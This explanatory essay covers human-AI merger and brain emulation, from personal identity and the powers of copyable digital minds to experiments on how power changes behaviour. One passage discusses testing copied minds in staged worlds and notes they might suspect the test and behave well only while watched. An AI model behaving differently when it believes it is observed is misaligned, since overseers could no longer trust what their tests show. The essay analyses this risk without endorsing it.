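In *The Future of the Mind* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider criticises the idea that people should merge with AI to keep up with it. She imagines someone who adds a chip to improve her working memory, years later adds another that connects her to the internet, and keeps adding enhancements. Schneider suspects that at some point the result may no longer be the same person. According to Futurism, she wrote in the Financial Times that Musk's project could amount to "suicide for the human mind".

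The news item *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's will be Suicide* describes an example that Schneider's article takes from a story by the science fiction writer Greg Egan. A chip called the jewel, implanted at birth, learns to imitate its owner's thoughts and behaviour by adulthood. Schneider doubts that the jewel could ever be the person, even if it works perfectly. While the brain and the jewel are both running, the jewel seems to be an excellent imitation of the person, and it is hard to see how discarding the brain would change that.

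The philosopher David Chalmers takes this worry seriously. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he imagines a scan that copies Dave into a computer without harming his brain. BioDave, the original, keeps Dave's house and friends, and most people would call DigiDave, the digital version, a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, it seems odd that he would become Dave because BioDave dies.

Chalmers then argues for the other side. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that do exactly what the old part did, and repeat this every month for 100 months. Dave behaves as he always has and notices nothing. If replacing 1% never turns him into someone else, the fully digital Dave at the end is still Dave. One can object that small changes often add up, as when someone goes bald one hair at a time. Chalmers answers that brains already replace their own matter over the years,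 and nobody thinks this is slowly killing us. He then imagines the replacement taking hours, then minutes, then seconds, and finds no obvious speed at which Dave would start to die. An opponent can still hold that Dave survives because he passes through partly replaced stages, which an instant copy skips.

Chalmers uses the same gradual procedure to argue that a digital mind could be conscious. If experience faded as the circuits went in, Dave would at some stage see in black and white, say, while sincerely insisting that his colour vision was fine. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that anyone could be so wrong about their own experience. But Dave would say the same words whether or not his experience had faded, so nobody else could check. According to *Biostasis*, a research roadmap on preserving and reviving people, some researchers think ordinary computers are the wrong kind of hardware,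 and that an emulation would need physical parts that interact as a brain's do.

Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person could survive gradual replacement, but would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. Researchers are developing the scan, however, and nobody can yet replace neurons one by one. His argument for gradual replacement also assumes that the new parts do exactly what the old ones did, whereas people would buy Schneider's chips because they did something new. Chalmers thinks a person could survive that too, if each stage followed reasonably closely from the last, but this relies on a view about what survival requires.

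The philosopher Derek Parfit offered a way round the question by arguing that identity is not what matters. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) quotes passages in which he says that psychological connectedness or continuity matters instead. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or still holding an intention. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of such links. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing of being ten, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 25, and so on. On this view, Dave could have what matters in survival twice over, in BioDave and in DigiDave, even though two people can't both be identical to him.

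Parfit's view makes copying less frightening, but it doesn't fully answer Schneider. A chain of small upgrades could link a person by continuity to a being who shared hardly any of their memories or aims. People who care about direct connections therefore have reason to stop upgrading early, though those who care only about continuity can accept the result.

Philosophers are divided too. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38% leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, while 31% leaned towards the view that the person would die. When philosophers were asked about uploading in the 2020 edition of the survey, more than half chose death and just over a quarter chose survival.

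Other people's safety depends less on whether an upload is the original person than on whether it resembles them. If DigiDave has Dave's character, his neighbours have as much reason to trust him as they had to trust Dave, whether or not he is Dave. Identity matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to upload, and to courts deciding whether DigiDave must keep Dave's promises or serve his sentence. If Schneider is right, a merger could kill the person who chose it even if it were safe for everyone else.

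### Powers that no person has had

A digital mind could run as fast as its hardware allowed. In the earlier dispute about implants, the human half of a merged agent was still limited to about 10 bits per second. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would handle about 10,000 bits per second, so emulation is the only route that speeds up the human part.

| Time on the clock | Time for a mind at 1,000 times human speed |
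|---|---|
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| 1 day | 2.7 years |
| 1 week | 19 years |
| 1 year | 1,000 years |

Copying multiplies the effect of speed. If 10,000 copies each run at 1,000 times human speed for one calendar year, together they live 10 million subjective years, as much time as 250,000 people spend working over 40-year careers.

The figure measures thinking time, and much of the world would not speed up. The copies would experience a six-month drug trial as a 500-year wait. They might also become too inflexible to compete. In *The Age of Em*, an economist's forecast of a world run by emulations, Hanson (2016) expects this to happen within a few subjective centuries, or a few months at this speed. The hardware would also have to run the 2024 simulation 120,000 times faster to get from 1/120 of human speed to 1,000 times human speed, and a faithful model would need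 more computation for every neuron.

Copying also changes the risk that power will be abused. Suppose one person in a million would abuse great power. A group of 10,000 different people has about a 1% chance of including at least one abuser. A group of 10,000 copies of one person has only a one-in-a-million chance, but if the original would abuse power, so would all the copies, and none would report the others. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes. Musk's hope that many powerful people would restrain one another doesn't apply to copies unless they have diverged.

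Copying allows a test that nobody can give an ordinary person. Before giving a mind real power, people could put a copy in a convincing virtual world where it seemed to rule a country, and see what it did. Shulman proposes testing copies in staged situations and inspecting the software directly. Hanson adds that emulations in unusual situations would suspect a test and behave especially well. That would improve their conduct but make the results less useful, because a mind might behave differently once it was sure the power was real.

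A digital mind could also save backups of itself. Hanson thinks emulations could store a copy every five subjective minutes, which at 1,000 times human speed is every 0.3 seconds. A backup would help with value drift, since other people could run the earlier version and ask what it thought of its successor. But they would need access to the backup, and the successor might want to delete it.

Anyone who stole a digital mind's saved file could try to persuade it repeatedly without it remembering earlier attempts, which no interrogator has been able to do. Suppose each new argument has one chance in 1,000 of persuading an honest official to reveal a password. Ordinarily, a few failures would put her on her guard. A thief with her saved copy could try 10,000 arguments, restoring the file after each one so that she never became suspicious. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least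 one worked would be over 99.99%. The thief could then use that argument on the running version.

Editing would be the most uncertain power. Shulman suggests that engineers could change the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes, try this on many copies, keep whatever worked and delete the failures. He expects most such changes to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so this would be a terrible way to make progress if the copies are conscious. The process would also select for whatever the experimenters measured, probably output at work.

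Being digital wouldn't necessarily let minds share memories easily. Each brain stores its memories in its own pattern of connections, so copying part of one brain into another wouldn't work like copying a photograph between phones. Hanson argues that even copies of the same person might have no easy way to combine what they had learned after they separated. Torres, however, expects uploaded minds to share memories directly, and The Nation (2026) warns that this would merge everyone into one hive mind.

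### Rivals or one loyal crowd?

If digital minds could be copied and run at high speed, a single person could do the work of a large organisation, a flaw in one mind could become a flaw in thousands, and human supervisors could not follow events as they happened. These conclusions follow from copying and speed alone, but predicting what society would look like also requires guessing what the copies would want and how markets and governments would respond.

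Hanson assumes cheap emulations and competitive, lightly regulated markets. Employers could then copy the best worker in any trade for little more than the cost of the hardware, so wages would fall towards that cost. The economy might double every few weeks. Copies of about 1,000 people would earn most of the wages, while ordinary humans lived comfortably on the margins. Many copies would start work in the morning and cease to exist by evening. Hanson thinks they would regard this as forgetting a day's work rather than as death.

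If firms are free to copy workers cheaply, the fall in wages is likely, but Hanson accepts that strong global regulation could prevent it. The claim that people would calmly agree to be ended each evening is a guess about psychology. A critical review of the book at Econlib (2016) argues that employers would avoid the problem by choosing unusually robot-like people, humble workaholics with little private life who would serve without complaint. If so, safety would depend on the characters of roughly a thousand people and on who picked them, and the average person's morals would hardly matter. Workers selected for obedience might be safe under a decent owner, but they would carry out a bad owner's orders just as diligently.

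Shulman expects something more unified: a superorganism, which he defines as a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group could save one member at her most alert, copy her for every short task and delete each copy afterwards, and no copy would object. The group would outcompete copies that wanted to live. It could also prevent value drift by replacing every copy with a fresh one before its loyalties changed.

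In war, this willingness could be deadly. Shulman imagines two powers, either of which could destroy the other by striking first but would lose 90% of its own members in the retaliation. Such losses would terrify ordinary people, but a superorganism might accept them because it could rebuild its numbers from saved files. At home, a ruler could fill the army and police with billions of copies of one loyal person and assign a watcher to every resident. The same methods could also enforce good rules. For example, two states that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams and regularly reset the inspectors to a saved state, so that neither side learned secrets it could use in an attack.

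Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that families and small teams often share values but nations rarely do, which suggests to him that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Copies that do different jobs have to adapt to them, and repeatedly resetting the copies to a common original would erase the skills they had gained. He thinks contracts would bring most of the same gains. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that it would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware.

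Hanson makes a good case that superorganisms would not take over the whole economy, where workers have to keep learning. His objection is weaker against the police state, because a guard can do the same job every day without learning much. One commenter on his post noted that the copies wouldn't have to agree about everything, as long as each valued obeying a particular hierarchy above its own life. A dictator would need to find only one such person to copy, whereas past dictators needed thousands of willing helpers, any of whom might have refused.

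### Early or late, before AI or after

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) think brain emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would allow fewer and slower copies at first and give society time to adjust. Processors have become much faster since they wrote, so some of that advantage is gone. Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

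Their other main condition is computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe to them if owners can protect their processing time. If processing time is easy to steal, a hostile group could take over other people's machines and fill them with its own copies, growing as fast as it could break in. Open research probably helps if computers can be kept secure, but may be dangerous if they can't. Because this argument is about attack and defence, it applies to kind and unkind minds alike. Even if the computers were secure, much would depend on who owned them.

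Bostrom asks whether it would be better for emulations to arrive before other forms of advanced AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he considers three possible benefits: people understand human minds better than they understand new kinds of AI, emulations might inherit human values, and the change might come more slowly. He doubts all three. Nobody knows how an edited emulation would behave, and a copy could do useful work without being accurate enough to keep the original's values. Human values also include some nasty ones, and it isn't clear that the change would be slower.

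Emulations might build advanced AI anyway, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that the arrival of emulations carries 10%. The emulations would then have to reduce the later risk from AI to about 11% to keep the total risk at 20%, since 1 − (0.9 × 0.89) is roughly 20%. They might manage this, because they would be faster than humans and closer in ability to the AI they had to control. But research on emulation could also teach engineers enough about the brain to build AI that used some of its methods without having human morals. Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect is unclear.

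Human-level AI now looks fairly certain to arrive before brain emulation, since AI is advancing much faster than brain scanning. That undermines Hanson's forecast, which assumes that other forms of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. If AI systems can already do most jobs by then, few employers will pay to run a copied brain. Emulation would also come too late to help people keep up with AI.

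If AI systems do the research, however, emulation might become possible much earlier than the neuroscientists expect. A person who uploaded this way would have to trust an AI system to copy their values faithfully. No one could check the copy against the original brain, because the scan would have destroyed it.

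## What power does to people: experiments and the records of leaders

Wei Dai, who suspects that people are safe only within a narrow range of situations, has said he would love to see empirical evidence of how much of a problem this is. Nobody can test a person who has the power of a merged mind, but for about fifty years psychologists have given volunteers a little power over one another and observed how they used it. Other researchers have studied presidents and dictators, who had much more power.

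Many of the experiments draw on a theory that the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published in 2003. According to Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, they define power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing. They distinguish it from status, the respect that others grant. For example, a tax inspector has power over a café owner even if the owner doesn't respect her.

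According to the theory, power loosens inhibition. People with power can expect rewards and little interference, so they notice opportunities, feel good, think fast and act on impulse. Those without it watch for threats, feel anxious, think carefully and hold back, because they depend on others. Power would make people act sooner on an impulse to help as well as an impulse to grab, so it doesn't necessarily make them worse.

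### Remembering power

The easiest way to study power is to ask people to remember having it. Some volunteers write about a time when they controlled something another person wanted. Others write about a time when someone had power over them, or about an ordinary encounter. They all then do a task, and the researchers assume that the memory has brought back the state of mind that went with it.

In a well-known 2006 experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked a few dozen students to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. Students who had first recalled having power were nearly three times as likely as the others to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view.

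The finding has not held up well. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the test in person and with online volunteers in the United States and Britain. Only the American online group leaned the predicted way. The overall odds ratio was 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). A ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference, so the data are consistent with a modest effect in either direction or none. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists another attempt. Many Labs 3, a project that repeated well-known experiments at many universities, found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking.

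Another early result was that recalling power makes people readier to act. *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"* tested this with 295 people, compared with 113 in the original study, and did not find the effect.

The task may not even make people feel powerful. When researchers ran it online with 288 students, those who recalled having power felt no more powerful than those who recalled an ordinary encounter. The students typically spent a little over two minutes on it, including reading the instructions. Lammers and colleagues (2017) defend the method, arguing that it works when the memory comes easily. They found that ease of recall mattered for effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour, both when they measured ease and when they manipulated it. That could explain some of the failures. But an effect that disappears when people struggle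 to remember having power is a poor guide to how power affects someone who has it all day and doesn't need to remember it.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues used the recall task in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012) to test whether the effect of power depends on character. They first measured moral identity, which is how much being fair, caring and honest matters to a person's sense of self. Then 102 students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, and each took between zero and ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100, but if people took too many, nobody would win. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 points and students with a strong one took about 5.5.

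If this is right, power makes decent people behave better. A similar pattern appeared in a survey of 173 working adults. But the experiment was small and used the less reliable method, and the survey can't show that power caused anything.

Later research suggests that power may strengthen whatever a person is thinking at the time, which may not reflect their lasting character. Lamprinakos and colleagues (2024), in work summarised by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, found that power could either raise or lower cheating. People whose first thoughts about cheating were unfavourable cheated less once they felt powerful, apparently because power made them more confident in those thoughts.

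### Power over real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave people actual power over money. They recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. Each leader decided how to split a sum with one or more anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. By default the leader got slightly more than a follower. A leader with one follower could give up 10 points to raise the follower's pay by 20, or gain 50 points while the follower lost 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, in which they gained 150 points and their followers lost 180 in total. In every harmful option, followers lost more than the leader gained.

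Some leaders had one follower and others had three. The figures show how likely leaders were to choose a harmful option.

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

In a second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions in three stages. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked everyone what a responsible leader should do. About 3% chose the harmful option, and the researchers told everyone the result. They then gave 72 leaders two extra followers in the second stage and the very profitable fourth option in the third. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never used it in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those who gained power.

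Part of that gap was there from the start. In the first stage, when all leaders had equal power, the estimated chance of choosing harmfully in all five rounds was 20% in the group that would gain power and 14% in the other. The change over time is therefore better evidence. The chance rose to 25% and then 39% in the group that gained power, and stayed between 13% and 15% in the other.

Chance decided who led and who gained power, so the rise can't be due to selfish people seeking the job. But power may not have changed anyone's values. The fourth option was worth about $3 a round, compared with about $1 for the old harmful option, and someone who wouldn't break a norm for $1 might always have been willing to do it for $3. Extra followers also spread the damage, so that three people each lost 20 points instead of one person losing 60. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem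 and compare it to a politician who steals a little from every taxpayer. Either explanation would still be a reason to worry about mergers, since a merger could offer larger gains and spread the harm over many more people.

Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire behaved better at the start, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of gaining power. This conflicts with DeCelles and colleagues' result. The Bendahan study had the stronger design, with real power and payments averaging $59. However, DeCelles and colleagues measured moral identity, which is not quite the same as honesty, and the Bendahan study, with 168 leaders, could have missed a moderate protective effect.

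Testosterone did seem to matter. Power increased harmful choices more than twice as steeply among leaders with high levels in their saliva as among those with low levels. But leaders with low levels also made more harmful choices when they had more power, so choosing leaders by hormone test would not remove the problem. The researchers did not change anyone's hormone levels, so the link might reflect something else that goes with testosterone.

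In the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, a second team looked for a similar link. They told 206 people that they had the best leadership score, then made half of them the boss of a group task, with control over their subordinates and the rewards. The team concluded that power corrupts by making people more narcissistic.

*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) used real payouts to test two parts of power separately. Having more followers made leaders reason less from moral principles, and having more payout options let them act in their own interest. Merging with machines could increase both parts, since it might let one person affect many more people in many more ways.

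In most of these games the leaders had at most a handful of followers, played for an hour or so, and ran no risk of getting caught. They also had to choose the harmful option themselves rather than leave it to an AI system. The games show that ordinary people take more when they safely can, but not whether the same people would betray a friend or let strangers die for a much larger prize.

### Pooling the results

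Four recent meta-analyses, which combine results from many studies, give a better overall picture than any single experiment. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) tests the whole of Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's theory. Zhang and Wei (2023) cover unethical behaviour. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) cover helping, giving and cooperating. In *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, Wei and Jiao (2025) compare holding power with feeling powerful.

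| Meta-analysis | Material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *The approach-inhibition theory of power* | 813 samples, 269,534 people | Powerful people pay more attention to rewards, feel better and act with less restraint |
| Zhang and Wei | 132 samples | Unethical behaviour is more common with more power and less common with more status |
| Zhu and colleagues | 106 results, 14,871 people | Experimentally induced power has no significant overall effect on kindness to others |
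| Wei and Jiao | 245 samples | Feeling powerful makes people bolder, but actually holding power also directly increases restraint |

The largest of the four supports the theory and finds that power works mainly through emotion. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), its lead author, Tyler Sabey, compares power to caffeine and says that power magnifies what is already there. Powerful people are more likely to help and to speak up, but also to take risks, act aggressively and sexually harass others. He says research has not yet shown how to get the benefits without the dangers. His analysis reports associations, so some of the link may arise because bold people win power more often.

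Zhu and colleagues avoid that problem by including only experiments in which the researchers induced the sense of power. About a third of their results come from unpublished work, which reduces the bias towards positive findings. Recalling power changed kindness by −0.03 standard deviations and putting people in a powerful role changed it by −0.10, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

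Zhu and colleagues found much larger effects of power when they separated acts that others could see from acts they couldn't. Power raised kindness by 0.75 when others could see the act and lowered it by 0.37 when they couldn't, although the second figure just misses statistical significance. This result would be important for merging with machines, because an agent who could hide its actions would have less reason to be kind.

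The evidence for it is thin, however. Only ten results involve visible acts, and four of those, including the three largest, appear to come from just two experiments, each counted twice, once as an unpublished work and once as an article. The sample sizes and the share of women are the same in both versions. The other six results still average about 0.6, but five of them also involved appeals to the giver's interests, so it is hard to tell whether people gave because others were watching or because giving would benefit them.

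Zhang and Wei's result on status suggests a similar safeguard. People whose standing depends on others' respect risk losing that standing if they behave badly. Most bosses and politicians need some of that respect to keep their power, but a person whose power came from an implant might not.

Wei and Jiao's finding may help explain why the experiments disagree. Someone with real power over others often has duties, colleagues and a reputation, all of which could make them more careful. A student recalling a past success feels powerful without having any of these. Merged people might be more like the student if their abilities came without an office and its duties.

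Together, the experiments suggest that power makes people act more freely on what they want and makes them somewhat more willing to break rules to get it. They don't support the stronger claim that power generally makes people less kind.

### Does wealth make people behave worse?

Wealth gives people a kind of power that lasts for years, so studying rich people might reveal effects that an hour in a laboratory can't. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff et al., 2012) reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically than lower-class people. They broke the law more often while driving, and in the laboratory they were more likely to take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation and cheat for a prize.

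The claim became famous, but later researchers mostly failed to confirm it. FORRT's entry on *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* lists three replications, of which two failed and one had mixed results. In one of the failures, *Social Status and Unethical Behavior*, Jung and colleagues (2023) repeated both field studies with larger samples and a plan registered in advance, and found no evidence that people of higher social class behaved worse. A critic had already calculated that the original run of positive results was unlikely, and suspected that some negative results had gone unreported.

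*Advancing the Psychology of Social Class with Large-Scale Replications in Four Countries* tested 35 hypotheses about class on 33,536 people in the United States, France, Switzerland and India. About half of the effects replicated. The idea that higher classes care about themselves and lower classes about others had relatively weak support, because people from higher classes seemed more oriented towards both themselves and others. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher class are slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively.

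Piff's studies should therefore no longer count as evidence that power corrupts. The newer results don't show that powerful people are safe either, because generosity is a smaller sacrifice for rich people, and many of them have little direct control over anyone.

### Presidents and prime ministers

Heads of government have far more power than any volunteer in an experiment, and many keep it for years. In *Hubris Syndrome* (2009), David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson studied about a century of American presidents and British prime ministers. They proposed that power can produce a personality disorder in people who did not have one before. They thought the risk was greatest when a leader had overwhelming success, years in power and few constraints.

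Owen and Davidson listed 14 signs of hubris syndrome and required at least three for a diagnosis. Most of the signs also belong to known disorders, chiefly narcissistic personality disorder, but at least one had to be among the five they considered unique to hubris. These include identifying oneself with the nation, using the royal "we", and being so sure that a course is morally right that its cost and practicality no longer seem to matter. They diagnosed the syndrome in five of about 36 leaders: David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush. They also saw hubristic traits in several others, and set aside leaders whose behaviour another illness might explain.

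Merged people might well meet all three of the conditions that Owen and Davidson thought dangerous, but the evidence the two gave for the syndrome is weak. They judged leaders from biographies and public records, already knowing how each one's time in office had turned out. That knowledge can make a bold decision that ended in disaster look like hubris, when it might have looked like courage if it had worked. They also had no comparison group of equally ambitious politicians who never reached the top. Confidence may have helped these leaders win office, and office may then have given them more chances to show it.

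Owen and Davidson claim that hubris syndrome usually fades once the leader loses power. If so, power caused at least part of the change. But the fading is difficult to establish, because a former prime minister also has fewer chances to be reckless. Someone who had merged permanently with a machine might never lose the power that caused the syndrome.

### When leaders die in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 who had died in office from illness or accident since the Second World War. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. A bad economy often causes ordinary changes of leader, so comparing growth before and after those changes is misleading. Jones and Olken examined whether growth changed more around the 57 deaths than it would have by chance.

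It did. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, which over ten years would make an economy about 16% larger or smaller. The effect was strong in autocracies, especially where the leader faced few constraints, but they could not detect one in democracies.

Their study suggests that institutions reduce both the damage a bad leader can do and the good an unusually able one can do. It doesn't show that power makes leaders worse, since growth could speed up or slow down after an autocrat's death, depending on who died and who took over. If merged people could get round courts, parliaments and rivals, much more would depend on their individual characters.

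The method covers only 57 leaders, mostly from a few decades of one century, and growth is a poor measure of cruelty or freedom. Countries with few constraints on leaders also differ in other ways, such as income, so the constraints may not explain the whole contrast. Even the strongest of these rulers needed human helpers, whom a merged ruler might not need.

### Who would volunteer?

Powerful people might behave badly for two reasons. Selection means that people already inclined to misuse power are more likely to seek or win it. Corruption here means that holding power makes people worse. Ordinary records of misconduct reflect both, which is why Bendahan and colleagues appointed their leaders at random.

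Government jobs can attract either dishonest or honest people. Economists have tested this by paying students according to dice rolls the students reported themselves, then asking what careers they wanted. Students who reported suspiciously good luck had probably cheated. *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort et al., 2019) found that in Denmark, which has much less corruption, honest students were more likely to want them. A possible explanation is that dishonest people are drawn to positions where they expect to get away with dishonesty. If so, who volunteered for a merger would depend partly on how closely others planned to watch merged people.

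The difference matters because each problem needs its own remedy. Suppose that 50 people in a population of 1,000 would abuse great power from the start. If 40% of them volunteer for an upgrade but only 10% of everyone else does, 20 of the 115 volunteers will be abusers. A good screening test might keep out 16 of the 20 and reject nobody else, or a lottery could choose people from the whole population. The last column adds corruption, assuming the upgrade turns one in ten of the remaining people into abusers.

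| How people are chosen | Abusers if power changes nobody | Abusers if power also corrupts one in ten of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, no screening | 17.4% | 25.7% |
| Volunteers, screened | 4.0% | 13.6% |
| Lottery | 5.0% | 14.5% |

Screening and lotteries work well against selection, but they don't prevent power from later corrupting people who had nothing wrong with them when they were chosen. Protection against corruption has to continue after the upgrade, for instance through limits on what upgraded people can do or a way to take the power back.

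The experiments give reason to expect both problems. If power magnifies existing traits, as Sabey believes, it matters who is selected. But Bendahan's leaders broke a norm they had endorsed, which suggests that selection would not be enough. Mergers may also attract unusual people, as Benson-Tilsen warned, and nobody knows whether those people would be more or less trustworthy than average.

A trial could separate the two effects if many people volunteered for an upgrade that was still modest and reversible. Researchers would choose half of the volunteers at random to go first and compare their conduct with that of the half still waiting. Since both halves had volunteered, any lasting difference between them would come from the upgrade. Comparing the waiting half with people who never volunteered would show how much volunteers differed from other people to begin with. However, the upgraded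 half would know researchers were observing them and might behave better than usual until the trial ended.

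## What happens when brains are altered: drug trials and implant patients

Nobody has run a trial of merging with a machine, but doctors and scientists have altered human brains in smaller ways. In controlled trials, healthy volunteers have taken drugs or had weak currents passed through their scalps. These trials can show cause and effect, but the changes are usually slight. Patients with electrodes inside their brains undergo much larger changes, but they have a serious illness, and researchers seldom have a similar group without electrodes for comparison.

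### Trying harder without thinking better

Some students and office workers take prescription stimulants hoping to think better. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested three of these drugs on 40 healthy people aged 18 to 35: methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Each volunteer took each drug once and a placebo once, at least a week apart, and neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which. After each dose, the volunteers solved puzzles that involved filling a bag with the most valuable set of items it could carry. A systematic approach helps with these puzzles, because one heavy, valuable item may take the place of two lighter ones worth more together.

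Methylphenidate made people spend about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and dextroamphetamine about 19 seconds longer. Both drugs led people to move six or seven more items in and out of the bag. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and could have been due to chance.

The extra work did not help. Volunteers found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, while the average value of the bags fell slightly. With all three drugs, each move added less value than with the placebo, a drop about as large as if the puzzles had become one and a half levels harder on a scale from 0 to 4. People on the drugs began more haphazardly, since their first full bag shared fewer items with the best one.

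People who made better moves than average on the placebo tended to make worse moves than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act on the brain in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. This inconsistency, along with the small sample of 40 volunteers and the use of single doses, makes the pattern among individuals less reliable than the average effect.

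Stimulants do seem to help with memory. *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* cites a meta-analysis in which methylphenidate had some effect on memory but did not significantly improve attention or executive function, which includes planning. According to *The impact of neuroscience on society*, methylphenidate and amphetamine mainly help people recall things after a delay. Someone who took one before an exam might therefore remember more facts but be no better at solving problems that need careful thought. If merging with a machine worked the same way, a person would make more decisions with more energy, but the same share of them would go wrong.

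### One skill at the expense of another

Weak electric currents can also change how well people learn. Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues (2010), in *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*, taught volunteers a set of invented number symbols over six days. During the training they passed a current through the scalp over the parietal lobes, which lie towards the back of the head and help people handle numbers. Learning improved when the current ran in one direction and got worse when it ran in the other.

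Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh, who had both worked on that study, later compared stimulation of two brain regions during number learning. They measured how fast people learned and how automatic the new knowledge became, as it is when most adults see that 7 is more than 2 without trying. The systematic review *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition* gives their results.

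| Region stimulated | Speed of learning | Automatic use of what people had learned |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior parietal cortex | Better | Worse |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Worse | Better |

The experiment was small, so the exact trade-off may not replicate. In two other studies cited in the review, the outcome depended on how anxious people were about maths or how well they calculated beforehand. But a researcher who had measured only learning speed would have called parietal stimulation a success. The result fits Yudkowsky's argument that the parts of the brain are tuned to one another, and it is a reason to test an enhanced person on many abilities, including some that nobody meant to change.

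### Can a drug make people more moral?

The best evidence on drugs and moral behaviour comes from two double-blind studies in which people could earn money by letting someone suffer electric shocks. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises the activity of the brain chemical serotonin. In the second study, 86 others took either a placebo or levodopa, a Parkinson's drug that raises dopamine.

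Each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. Sometimes the volunteer would receive the shocks and sometimes an anonymous stranger would, but the volunteer always got the money. The shocks were mildly painful, and at the end a computer picked one choice and carried it out. Crockett and colleagues described the choices with a model that, leaving out a correction for people's dislike of losses, is

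value of accepting = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks.

The number κ measures how much a person dislikes causing pain. At κ = 0 they would accept any number of shocks for any profit, and as κ approaches 1 they would give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. The researchers used these values to work out how much money people wanted for each extra shock.

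| Who gets the shock | Price on placebo | Price on citalopram |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | 35p | 60p |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p |

Going by each group's average price per shock, a volunteer on placebo would accept £5 to give a stranger ten more shocks (50p each), and a volunteer on citalopram would refuse. Over the whole experiment, people on citalopram chose about 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and about 30 fewer for themselves. On placebo they valued the stranger's pain at about 1.26 times their own, and on citalopram at about 1.22 times, so the drug made them more reluctant to cause pain without making them more altruistic.

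Levodopa seemed to make people slightly more selfish. Those who took it no longer showed a clear preference for sparing the stranger, and they gave the stranger about ten more shocks than people on placebo. This effect was only just statistically significant, and a direct test found no significant difference between the two drugs in this respect.

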